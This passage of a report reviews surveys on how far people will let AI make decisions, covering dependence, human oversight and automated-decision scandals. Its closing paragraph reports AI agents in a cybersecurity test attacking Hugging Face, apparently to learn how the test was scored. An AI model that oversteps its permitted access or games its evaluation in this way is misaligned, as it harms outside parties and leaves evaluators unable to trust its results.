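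| Decision | Would leave it to AI | What else people could answer | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, loans, college admission, parole, medical priority | Under 10% for each | AI may assist, or no AI at all | Rutgers |
| Approving their own mortgage or loan | 25% | Degrees of unwillingness | YouGov |
| Negotiating the price of a major purchase | 28% | Degrees of unwillingness | YouGov |
| Assigning tasks and schedules as their supervisor | 15% | Unwilling | Quinnipiac University |
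| Reading medical scans, if AI is proven more accurate | 3% | A human alone, or both together | Quinnipiac University |

In the Quinnipiac University poll, 51% opposed the military's use of AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Quinnipiac did not specify whether an officer would approve each target before anyone fired, so supporters could have had very different arrangements in mind. YouGov specified that AI would choose the targets and fire the weapons without human review, and 57% said they definitely would not allow it.

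The Quinnipiac poll also gives some reason to doubt that young people will get used to delegating decisions to AI. Adults born from 1997 onwards were the most likely to say they knew a lot about AI, and they opposed using it to select targets by 69% to 24%. Those born before 1946 leaned in favour, and half of them said they knew hardly anything about AI.

### Accuracy is only part of the objection

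People may refuse to leave a decision to AI simply because they expect it to decide badly. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens around the start of April, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. Only 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones. Half thought AI was worse than professionals at choosing job candidates, and 57% said the same of judging court cases. 52% thought it would still be a worse judge in ten years.

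But 32% said that AI was already at least as good as professionals at choosing job candidates. That is more than three times the share in the Rutgers survey who would let AI make the final hiring decision. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some people who rate AI highly at choosing candidates still want a person to decide. They may want a decision-maker who can hear an explanation or whom they can blame.

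Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool was proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, to separate concerns about accuracy from the wish for a human. Even then, only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 14% wanted a human alone and 81% wanted both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, takes this as evidence that people lack trust in AI.

The answers do not quite show that people would accept a worse result to keep a doctor involved, because respondents were told that AI beats a human, but not that it beats a human and AI together. A patient who thinks two readers will catch more errors than one has a sensible reason to choose the combination, however much they trust the software. To find out what people would give up, a pollster would have to tell them that adding the doctor makes the result worse, as can happen when doctors overrule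 correct readings. The 14% who chose a human alone are better evidence of a preference that has little to do with accuracy, because they turned down a reader described as superior.

People's views about responsibility are harder to interpret. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults about generative AI. Only 22.3% agreed that these systems can make the right decisions without human supervision, and only 20.2% agreed that they can distinguish right from wrong. Yet about 65% agreed that the systems should be responsible for the consequences of their decisions.

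Some respondents probably meant the companies behind the systems. Taken literally, though, their answer assigns responsibility to software that cannot resign or pay compensation, and that most of the same respondents did not think had a sense of right and wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio warned against this way of thinking, arguing that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who deploy them. The director of a benefits office, for example, could escape criticism if claimants blamed the software.

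### AI in place of politicians

Most Americans also seem unwilling to leave government to AI. The Pew Research Center found that 60% want AI to play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. In the April YouGov survey, 47% thought AI was worse than professionals at writing legislation and 12% thought it was better, though a quarter were unsure.

The best-known contrary finding comes from a survey that IE University in Spain published in 2021. It asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they would support reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to their data. Fifty-one per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of the British respondents were against. Outside Europe, three quarters of the Chinese respondents supported the idea and 60% of the Americans opposed it.

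The question combines two proposals: cutting the number of politicians and giving their seats to an algorithm. Cutting the number of politicians is popular in many countries regardless of who gets their seats, so a Spaniard who was fed up with parliament could have chosen the algorithm to express that. Human members would also keep the other seats, so the answers don't show whether people want AI to make laws alone. The survey came out before ChatGPT, when few of the respondents had probably used an AI system that gave political opinions.

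The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people in dozens of countries through its Global Dialogues, has likewise reported that many participants trust AI chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. Trusting a chatbot is different from being willing to be governed by one, but both findings suggest that people judge AI against the particular humans it would replace.

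An American poll partly supports this. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a survey in which the polling firm Morning Consult asked people to choose between AI and various other sources. The forum that published it holds a gala whose sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. In every comparison, more people chose the other source than AI. They chose doctors over AI by 63% to 16%, but Congress by only 45% to 24%, and among daily users, almost as many chose AI as Congress. Asked which professions they would accept AI replacing, 12% of people named members of Congress, 8% family doctors and 5% hairdressers, while more than half named none.

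Opinion is less settled on administration, which makes up much of government, than on lawmaking. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a panel that University of Pennsylvania researchers recruited by random sampling. In February and March, 24% expected AI to have a positive effect on the effectiveness of government services over the next ten years and 31% expected a negative one. The rest expected equal positive and negative effects or weren't sure. Republicans leaned slightly positive and Democrats clearly negative. This question comes closest to the case of the benefits office, but it measures expectations about the quality of the service, and a person could expect AI to clear the backlog and still object to letting it refuse a claim.

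### What people already do

People are using AI more even as they describe these limits. In the Rutgers series, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, and 27% now use AI every day. Among employed adults, use at work rose from 32% to 44%. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, shows that the share using AI at work at least occasionally also rose between April and November 2025, from 48% to 61% among men and from 34% to 49% among women.

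The rise is less steady on other measures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked mostly the same people twice about their AI use in the past month. The share who had not used AI rose from 16% in the spring of 2026 to 21% in the summer, while the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Holidays may account for some of this, because near-daily use fell most among adults under 30, many of whom are students. The Rutgers figure, by contrast, counts anyone who has ever used a tool, so it still includes someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 and disliked it.

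People can use AI and still consistently want it kept out of parole decisions, because a prisoner cannot ignore a parole decision the way someone can ignore a chatbot's explanation of a contract. Some people also use AI because they have to. Rutgers found that 31% of employed adults say their job requires it.

Still, some people use AI for things that others think it should not do. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens in early April, 54% said that publicly available AI tools should not provide medical information, even if they stop short of a definitive diagnosis. Yet 30% had asked AI for health advice, and another 22% would consider it. These answers are not necessarily inconsistent, because the 42% who would not consider asking may be largely the people who would forbid it. Inconsistency seems more likely on voting. Seventy-three per cent told YouGov that AI tools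 should not be allowed to recommend how people should vote, while a third of respondents to the Washington AI Network survey said they were likely to ask AI which candidate best matched their views before the November elections. The two groups are large enough to overlap, though some people may distinguish between finding a match and taking a recommendation.

People who use AI daily are much more willing to leave decisions to it than people who never use it. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of those who used AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate a major purchase for them without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Among workers, 69% of daily users said they would let it assign their tasks and set their schedule, compared with 14% of those who never used it.

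People who already trust AI may be the ones who use it most, in which case its spread need not change anyone's limits. But if daily use makes people more willing to delegate, the limits that Americans describe in 2026 may be temporary. A single survey cannot show which explanation is correct. In the Rutgers series, use rose by 22 percentage points while overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely moved, at 46%, which is slight evidence against rapid change.

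That average combines opposite trends in the two parties. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency changed hands in between, so some people's answers may have reflected who governs AI rather than what it can do. Confidence is also not the same as willingness to delegate. A better test would be to ask the same people about the same five decisions before and after they started using AI.

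Daily use does not appear to make people better judges of when to rely on AI. Rutgers asked people whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%, but 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of the public.

Many people also act on what AI tells them without checking it. In the Washington AI Network survey, about a quarter of adults had done so in the previous week, as had 58% of those who used AI several times a day. They had left part of a decision to AI at least on that occasion, although few would have described it that way. The figures on regular habits are less alarming than the survey's announcement suggests. It reports that 15% of Americans always check AI's answers and 18% do so most of the time, and concludes that fewer than a third of users check consistently. But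 it also reports that a third of Americans have never used a chatbot. If the percentages cover all adults, as the wording suggests, about half of users check always or most of the time.

### When the person with the final say usually agrees

Throughout the benefits office's decline, a caseworker signed every letter, so anyone there who wanted a person to make the final decision had that on paper. They presumably also wanted that person to read the file, be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and have time to disagree. Polls that offer a choice between AI alone, AI with a human, and a human alone do not distinguish between this kind of review and a signature.

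The 81% who chose a combination of human and AI for medical scans could have had different procedures in mind. A radiologist could examine the scan and write down a conclusion before seeing what the software found, which keeps the radiologist in practice. Or the software could mark the scan first and the radiologist confirm the marks, which could leave the radiologist worse at reading scans alone, like the doctors in the colonoscopy study.

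The research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling of addresses. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that workers used 66% of AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid 5%. A fifth of the workers said AI now handled all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, followed by reading work documents and maintaining records.

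This does not show that two thirds of AI's work goes unexamined. Someone can read a summary carefully and find nothing to correct, and in most cases AI had done only part of the task. But the second finding is relevant to dependence, because colleagues who are no longer given the work lose the practice they got from doing it.

If caseworkers at a benefits office accept 97 of every 100 recommendations from their software, either the software is good or the caseworkers have stopped checking. A manager could find out by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the caseworkers catch. Someone answering a poll is roughly in the position of an outsider who knows only that a person signs each decision and can't tell whether that person checks it.

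The published results of these American polls include no question about a human who routinely agrees with the AI. The closest may be in surveys of adults in Britain by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. These covered particular uses of AI, and their lists of possible concerns included professionals relying too heavily on the technology instead of their own judgement. But respondents could tick that concern without saying what they would do about it. A pollster could instead describe an official who approves 97 of every 100 recommendations after a minute with each file, and ask who is really making the decision. A follow-up could ask whether people would accept a longer wait, or higher taxes, for an official who worked through each file first. Support for a human final say might be much weaker if it meant accepting either one.

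People would also need to know that AI was involved. About three quarters of Americans told Rutgers that employers, companies and schools should disclose when they use AI to evaluate or decide about people, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don't think they have a say whether AI is used*, based on a survey in June 2026, found that many people do not think they have a say over whether their doctors use AI in their care, and would like more say. A patient in that position may want a human to have the final say but have no way to find out whether the doctor has ever disagreed with the software.

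## What people fear, in their own words and when prompted

A person who wants a human to decide on parole may think the software is biased, or may fear that judges who rely on it will lose the ability to decide without it. Polls about particular decisions seldom distinguish between these reasons. Researchers have studied people's fears about AI by offering them a list of worries, asking them to write down their own, having them compare AI to something familiar, or bringing them together to discuss it for hours. The results differ so much that the public can seem preoccupied with dependence on AI or hardly aware of it, depending on which result is quoted.

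### What Americans told Pew

In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked the same 5,023 adults both prompted and open-ended questions about AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, and the margin of error is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. But the response rate was only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, and weighting cannot fully make up for that.

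Half of the respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and the concerned share has barely changed since. Quinnipiac University also found more concern than excitement in March 2026.

In a Pew survey, 57% of respondents rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, and 25% rated its benefits that way. People who gave a high or low rating then explained their main reason in their own words, and researchers sorted each answer into one or more categories.

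| Reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| AI makes it harder to know what is true | 18% | 10% |
| People may be unable to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| People will use AI for crime and other harm | 11% | 6% |

The last column multiplies each share by the 57% who rated the risks high, which converts it to a share of all adults. The result is about 15% for the erosion of abilities and connections (0.57 × 0.27) and about 10% for control (0.57 × 0.17).

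The first of these figures is a little too low, because about a third of the people who rated AI's *benefits* as low, or 6% of adults, also gave the erosion of human abilities as their reason. Many of them presumably rated the risks as high too, so between 15% and 21% of adults raised this worry somewhere in the survey.

Neither category exactly matches the fear of slow dependence or of runaway machines. The erosion category covers laziness, weaker creative and critical thinking, and poorer relationships. One woman in her thirties wrote that many people seek "the path of least resistance", and that overcoming obstacles forms character. A schoolteacher wanted adults who remember a world without AI to pass on curiosity and problem-solving to children. Both were thinking about what kind of people AI users will become, and neither mentioned delegating decisions to AI.

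On control, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who expected society to be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried about governments failing to keep up with a technology. An AI system resisting its operators is a different fear, and so is a benefits office being unable to work without its software. One quotation cannot represent a whole category, but this one shows that a researcher can file an answer about regulation under "control".

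Far more people shared these worries when Pew asked about them directly. Fifty-one per cent were extremely or very concerned that AI would worsen people's ability to do things on their own, and another 31% were somewhat concerned. Forty per cent expected AI to make people worse at making difficult decisions, while 19% expected it to make them better. Sixty-one per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% a year earlier.

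### Why a prompt finds more worry

Much of the gap between 15% and 51% arises because people usually recognise more worries when prompted than they think of on their own. Pew also asked for people's *main* reason, so someone who fears deepfakes most and lost skills second will probably write about deepfakes but still tick "very concerned" about skills.

Another difference is that Pew asked everyone the prompted question, but asked only those who had rated the risks as high to explain their rating. The 26% who rated the risks as medium were not asked to explain theirs, although a person can think AI's risks are moderate overall and still be very concerned about one of them.

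Pew also asked about the opposite danger, that people will miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. Only 21% were highly concerned about that, 30 points fewer than for the loss of ability, and 40% had little or no concern. If respondents had simply agreed with every worry the pollster named, the figures for the two dangers would have been similar. The difference suggests that the loss of ability does bother people more, though it is easy to call something a concern, and Pew did not ask what anyone would give up to prevent it.

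The 15% and 51% figures are therefore useful for different questions, and neither is the true level of concern. A charity planning a leaflet about lost skills can infer from the 51% that many readers would recognise the problem. The 15% is more useful to a minister who wants to know whether constituents will write to her about it unprompted.

Among adults under 30, 57% were highly concerned about people's ability to do things on their own, compared with 46% of those aged 65 and over, so nostalgia does not explain the concern well. The younger group was also more likely to expect AI to harm creative thinking (61% to 42%). About one in three of the younger group reported interacting with AI at least several times a day, so some may be describing themselves or their friends. Older people were more likely to say they were unsure.

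A survey question's wording can also hide the fact that a decision is being delegated to AI. In Pew's survey, 70% of respondents thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefit claims, and about three in ten wanted it to play a big one. Only 27% accepted any role for AI in decisions about how to govern the country. Searching for fraud sounds like clerical work, but a family flagged by the software may lose its income during the investigation, as happened to thousands of Dutch parents. Support would probably have been much lower if Pew had asked whether AI should decide which claimants to accuse, since few people told the Rutgers researchers that AI should decide on loans or parole.

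Kathy Peach of Nesta, an innovation charity, reports a British poll about AI in public services. Over-reliance on algorithms was among the greatest worries, at 45%, along with inaccuracy and data privacy. A question about public services may make people think of over-reliance more readily than a question about AI in general, since most people have dealt with an official who could not override the computer.

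Nesta also made people choose between two statements. Forty-one per cent leaned towards the view that AI is "dangerous and/or unproven technology" that the public sector should not use, and 29% towards the view that it can transform services and should be widely adopted. The first statement covers both people who think AI is dangerous and people who only want to see it tested. Neither statement fits someone who would accept AI sorting a benefits office's post but not handling claims.

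### Machines beyond human control

Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden asked people directly whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, and 33.9% said it would. This was one of six possible developments in their survey, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). Respondents said whether or not AI would lead to each one. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 adults from a random sample of 4,046 answered online or on paper.

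That is more than three times the share of Americans who volunteered a worry about control to Pew, and the form of the question probably accounts for much of the difference. Respondents had to choose between "will" and "will not", including those who thought the two were about equally likely. They could also answer "will" without being very worried, because the question was about what they expected and not how much it troubled them.

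Another answer suggests that people did not treat the question strictly as a forecast. Only 28.4% expected AI to lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans. At least one respondent in twenty therefore expected machines that are superintelligent and out of control but still unable to do all human work. These beliefs can be consistent, since a superintelligent machine might still be unable to do some manual jobs, such as cutting hair. A simpler explanation is that uneasy people expressed their unease by agreeing that AI would be "beyond human control", while the question about jobs made them think about particular jobs.

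Fors Connolly and colleagues also used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. In the largest group, the optimists (47% of the sample), 11% expected uncontrollable machines. In the next largest (42%), 65% did. About 70% of this second group also expected mass unemployment, and about as many expected serious harm to democracy. Four in five people in this group still expected AI to bring medical breakthroughs, so they were not hostile to technology in general.

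People who believe machines will become uncontrollable therefore tend to have other bad expectations of AI, and their belief may reflect a general view of how AI will turn out as much as any opinion about machines. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual scenario also includes people losing their work and their political influence. Swedes who expect those losses often expect a sudden disaster too, whereas specialists tend to present the two as alternatives. The survey did not cover lost skills or dependence, so it is unclear whether worries about these go along with the others.

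### What AI is like

People often find it hard to say what they think of a complicated technology, especially if they have used it little, so a survey that asks for their reasons may miss worries they can't put into words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and explain their answer. They collected answers from about a thousand people a month over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and discarded those that resembled answers ChatGPT gave. Software grouped the remaining 11,790 comparisons by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20.

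The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Threatening comparisons were rarer, such as those with a growing lifeform (2%), which Cheng and colleagues describe as "potentially beyond human control", and a thief (0.5%).

That 2% is a poor estimate of how many people fear losing control. Cheng and colleagues' examples from this group are mild, such as a plant that turns its surroundings into a flower or fruit, and a tree of knowledge that keeps growing. The fear also appears in other groups. The robots include the Terminator, and the animals include a tame wolf and a dog that may suddenly bite.

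None of the 20 groups of metaphors for AI is about a crutch or a drug, the comparisons one might expect from people worried about dependence. One respondent did describe dependence, comparing AI to smartphones and expecting it to make everyone "lazier and less capable over time". The same person imagined giving a caveman a device that makes fire and wheels without letting him learn to make them himself, but didn't say what would happen if the device broke.

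Another respondent compared AI to a deity that has enough data to make sound decisions on a grand scale but lacks the empathy that keeps them fair. If a benefits office's software wrongly refused someone's claim, that person might make a similar complaint. The complaint is about the fairness of a delegated decision rather than loss of control, since it would still apply if the office could switch the software off.

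The question was about how AI works, so people had no particular reason to mention their fears. Their comparisons were mostly friendly and became friendlier over the period. Cheng and colleagues' measure of warmth rose by 41% and their measure of human-likeness by 34%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to an assistant, a friend or a teacher, and fewer to a computer or a search engine.

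Half of Americans told Pew during the same period that they were more concerned than excited about AI. People can like an assistant and still worry about what will become of them once they rely on it, so the two findings are compatible. The change matters for delegation because people hand work to assistants and take advice from teachers. Those who compared AI to a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, so the comparison was more often a compliment, though it sounds like a warning about human submission.

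### What people say after discussing it

In a deliberative forum, a cross-section of the public reads briefing material, questions experts and discusses the subject in small groups. Organisers survey the participants before and after, and sometimes survey a control group that does not deliberate. Several recent forums have been about AI agents, which carry out tasks that a user delegates to them, such as making a booking or transferring money.

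Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative forum in October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about a thousand. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, deliberation made people in several of the countries considerably more positive about AI. Fewer participants agreed afterwards that agents which act on their own initiative are intrusive. More agreed that agents help people become more creative, the opposite of what most of Pew's American respondents expected. Participants also used AI more after the forum. In Turkey, the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

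The participants still wanted to keep control. They preferred to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without telling them. But none of the opinion changes that CDDRL reports concern dependence. The discussions might have changed opinion on that too, in either direction. The participants had read about costs as well as benefits, but a company that sells AI products helped to run the event, and a different organiser might have listed different costs.

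A second forum, in November 2025, brought together 503 people from the United States and India. Meta, Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Those questions prompt people to think about whether a single transaction goes well or badly, much more than about how ten years of such transactions might affect them.

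A survey that fed into the forum produced similar answers. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* drew on more than a thousand people around the world. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if this made them slower. People also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo. Among those who use AI for work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error.

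Peach argues that people's fears can turn into more practical criticism as they learn more about particular AI tools. The forums fit that description, since participants moved from debating whether to allow agents to setting conditions for allowing them. Those conditions resemble the specialists' test of control, which is whether people can correct, overrule or withdraw what they have delegated.

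However, the participants applied these conditions to one action at a time. A user can cancel a wrong hotel booking and still rely on the agent for every other trip. In the benefits office, a caseworker approved each decision before it took effect, and claimants could appeal. The office would therefore have met most of the forum's conditions on the day its director found she could not switch the software off. People who want a human to step in also assume that somebody will notice the error and know the right answer.

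### From lost skill to lost control

Specialists who worry about gradual loss of control connect loss of skill with loss of control, which Pew counted separately. They reason that people who stop practising a skill can no longer tell when the machine is wrong, and so can no longer overrule it. There is very little published evidence that members of the public reason this way, although many hold the beliefs that the reasoning depends on.

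Pew found that 51% of adults are highly concerned about the erosion of people's abilities and 61% want more control over AI in their lives, so between 12% and 51% hold both opinions. But a person can hold both without connecting them. For example, someone may dread that children will stop thinking for themselves and, separately, resent the AI summary above every set of search results. Researchers could file one open-ended answer under both erosion and control, so counting and reading the answers that fall under both would give a first estimate of how many people make the connection unprompted.

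The nearest thing to it comes from a British public dialogue. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes five workshops that the research company Ipsos held for the government. Forty-five people took part, for thirteen and a half hours each over four weeks. They discussed the skills people will need as AI develops, which led them to talk about the skills they might lose.

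On AI in the home, participants predicted that people might come to rely on devices such as smart speakers and heating apps that they could not repair, because they did not understand how the devices worked. This resembles the plot of Forster's story. The helplessness they described comes from missing knowledge rather than lost skill, since hardly anyone ever knew how to repair a smart speaker.

Participants' views on health care come closer to the specialists' argument. They feared that relying on AI for diagnosis would weaken health workers' skills and judgement, and they wanted clear rules for human oversight, partly to preserve those skills. The specialists are more concerned that health workers who lose their skills won't be able to oversee the AI. If a hospital lets either oversight or skill lapse, it will lose the other too, because doctors stay in practice by examining scans and need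 that practice to examine them usefully.

With self-driving cars, participants valued human control in life-threatening situations and worried that people would lose the ability to drive and to spot hazards. Together, these concerns imply that the person who takes the wheel in an emergency will not have driven for years, but Seaman and colleagues list them separately, one as about safety and the other as about essential skills. One woman who opposed self-driving cars called driving a life skill and felt that losing it changes people. Her concern is closer to that of the American who wrote about obstacles and character than to a fear of crashing.

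Participants also insisted on a human "switch off", and some wanted to be sure that robots would not take control of humankind. A switch is a reasonable safeguard against a robot taking control, but it would not help people who can no longer manage without the technology. These findings summarise the views of 45 people, and the researchers sometimes had to infer which skills mattered because participants found that hard to put into words. Ipsos did not measure opinions before and after the dialogue, so it is unknown whether the discussions made anyone more or less worried about dependence.

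The sociologist Jacy Reese Anthis, who also led the study of newspapers and Twitter posts, and researchers at Google DeepMind ran an experiment in which people delegated a small decision instead of imagining doing so. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 746 Americans each helped divide a budget for AI safety in three ways, in random order: by joining a written discussion with four AI agents, by giving an interview to an agent that then spoke for them in such a discussion, and by giving an interview to a single AI system that drew up the budget alone.

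On a ten-point scale, participants gave an average of 7.6 to speaking for themselves, 6.9 to being represented by an agent and 6.1 to the single system. Most thought their agent had represented them accurately, and this explained almost none of the gap between the first two scores. Handing over the discussion bothered people even when the agent did it well. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt the agent had been "steamrolled".

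The participants lost their say for only a few minutes, which is too short a time to lose a skill. There was a slight sign that being absent from the argument gave them less chance to reconsider, since they changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after being represented, compared with 15.4 after speaking for themselves.

Other participants had the opposite complaint. When speaking for themselves, they found it hard to keep up with the AI agents, and some thought that representing themselves was too demanding. Nobody had taken the task away from them, but a person who finds a discussion too fast has a good reason to send an agent to the next one, and will then have had less practice for later discussions.

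## How opinion moved when real cases reached the news

People have lost money, university places and their freedom because an institution trusted its software. When such a case reaches the news, researchers can compare public opinion before and after it if a pollster asked similar people the same question both times.

### Four failures of automated public decisions

The best-known cases began before ChatGPT existed, and most of the software was simple. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority's software could give higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and staff investigated families with high scores. For years officials and courts read the law so strictly that a family might have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and many parents owed tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 "Unprecedented Injustice", a parliamentary committee's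 report, criticised ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The government resigned a month later, but the prime minister's party again won the most seats in the March 2021 election. Voters were also concerned with the pandemic, so the result is poor evidence of their views on automated decisions.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that a clerk could have done by hand. The government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If a woman was unemployed for half the year and earned A$26,000 in the other half, averaging assigned her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. She therefore appeared to have hidden income and to owe the government money, and she had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years before.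 In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. In England the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a formula that adjusted teachers' predicted grades to fit each school's past results. The formula lowered almost four in ten A-level grades, and a strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a university place. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and four days after the results came out the government went back to the teachers' grades. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that "a mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades, although his ministers had asked the regulator to keep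 grades in line with earlier years.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators and staff of offences such as theft and false accounting, largely because the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, had shown money missing from their branches. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported doubts about Horizon in 2009, and in 2019 the High Court found that its faults could have caused such shortfalls. But the largest public reaction came in January 2024, after ITV broadcast a four-part drama about the victims. More than a million people signed a petition to strip the Post Office's former chief executive of an honour, and within days the government promised a law to overturn the convictions. A pollster who compared opinion before and after the 2019 judgment might have found no change and concluded that the public did not care.

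Reporters and official inquiries mostly described these cases as injustices to particular people, and looked for ministers, officials or executives to hold responsible. They paid less attention to whether the institution could still make decisions without its software, which greatly affected how quickly it could put things right. The exam grades were easy to correct because teachers had already assessed every pupil, and the government could use those assessments instead. Robodebt had removed most of the staff checks that used to catch errors. People who ran post offices could not see the records they needed to challenge Horizon's figures.

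There is little evidence of how these cases changed opinion about automated decisions. Soon after the exam results, YouGov polled British adults for BCS, the professional body for computing, on which organisations they trusted to use algorithms to make decisions about them. Fifty-three per cent trusted none, and only 7% trusted the education sector. Without an earlier poll with the same question, nobody can tell how much of this distrust was new, though it looks like a reaction to the grades.

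### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss survey provides a better comparison, partly because it happened to begin several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022, then put the same questions to a new sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. The questions covered seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a course of therapy and releasing a prisoner.

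People rated how acceptable it would be for AI to make each decision, and said who should make it. The table averages their answers across the seven decisions and leaves out the few who did not know.

| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
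| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%. The drop in acceptance was statistically significant for four or five of the seven decisions (the paper gives both numbers). For the most serious decisions, such as releasing a prisoner or stopping therapy, about 40% of the second sample wanted no AI involvement.

Support for letting AI decide while a person checks fell the most between 2022 and 2023. That arrangement is much like the one at the benefits office once its caseworkers accepted almost every recommendation. Support for letting AI decide alone had little room to fall, because few people wanted that even in 2022. Two thirds of the answers in 2023 still favoured some combination of human and AI, so the Swiss had not turned against AI advice in general.

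The survey is unusually relevant to delegated decisions because Baumann and colleagues introduced it by describing systems already in use and obvious improvements to them, and asked people to disregard machines that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Some people may have thought of such films anyway, but the questions were about loans and diagnoses, so the fall in acceptance is probably not mainly due to a fear of killer robots.

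It is harder to say what caused the fall. By summer 2023, 96% of the second sample had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. But people had become stricter about decisions that had little to do with ChatGPT, such as whether to release a prisoner. They may have noticed a chatbot's mistakes and assumed that other AI systems made them too. They may also have heard the warnings about extinction and the calls for a pause in the spring of 2023. AI's share of Swiss news coverage roughly tripled over the period, so even people who had never used ChatGPT heard much more about AI.

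University graduates' views changed little, while people with less education became more critical. If experience with ChatGPT had been the main cause, graduates might have changed most, since they were probably among its heavier users. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. These differences suggest that people interpreted the same news differently. They do not isolate ChatGPT's effect, because there was no similar country without ChatGPT to compare with Switzerland.

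### The summer and autumn of 2026

The events of 2026 were closer to the fear that the Swiss researchers had asked people to ignore. According to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

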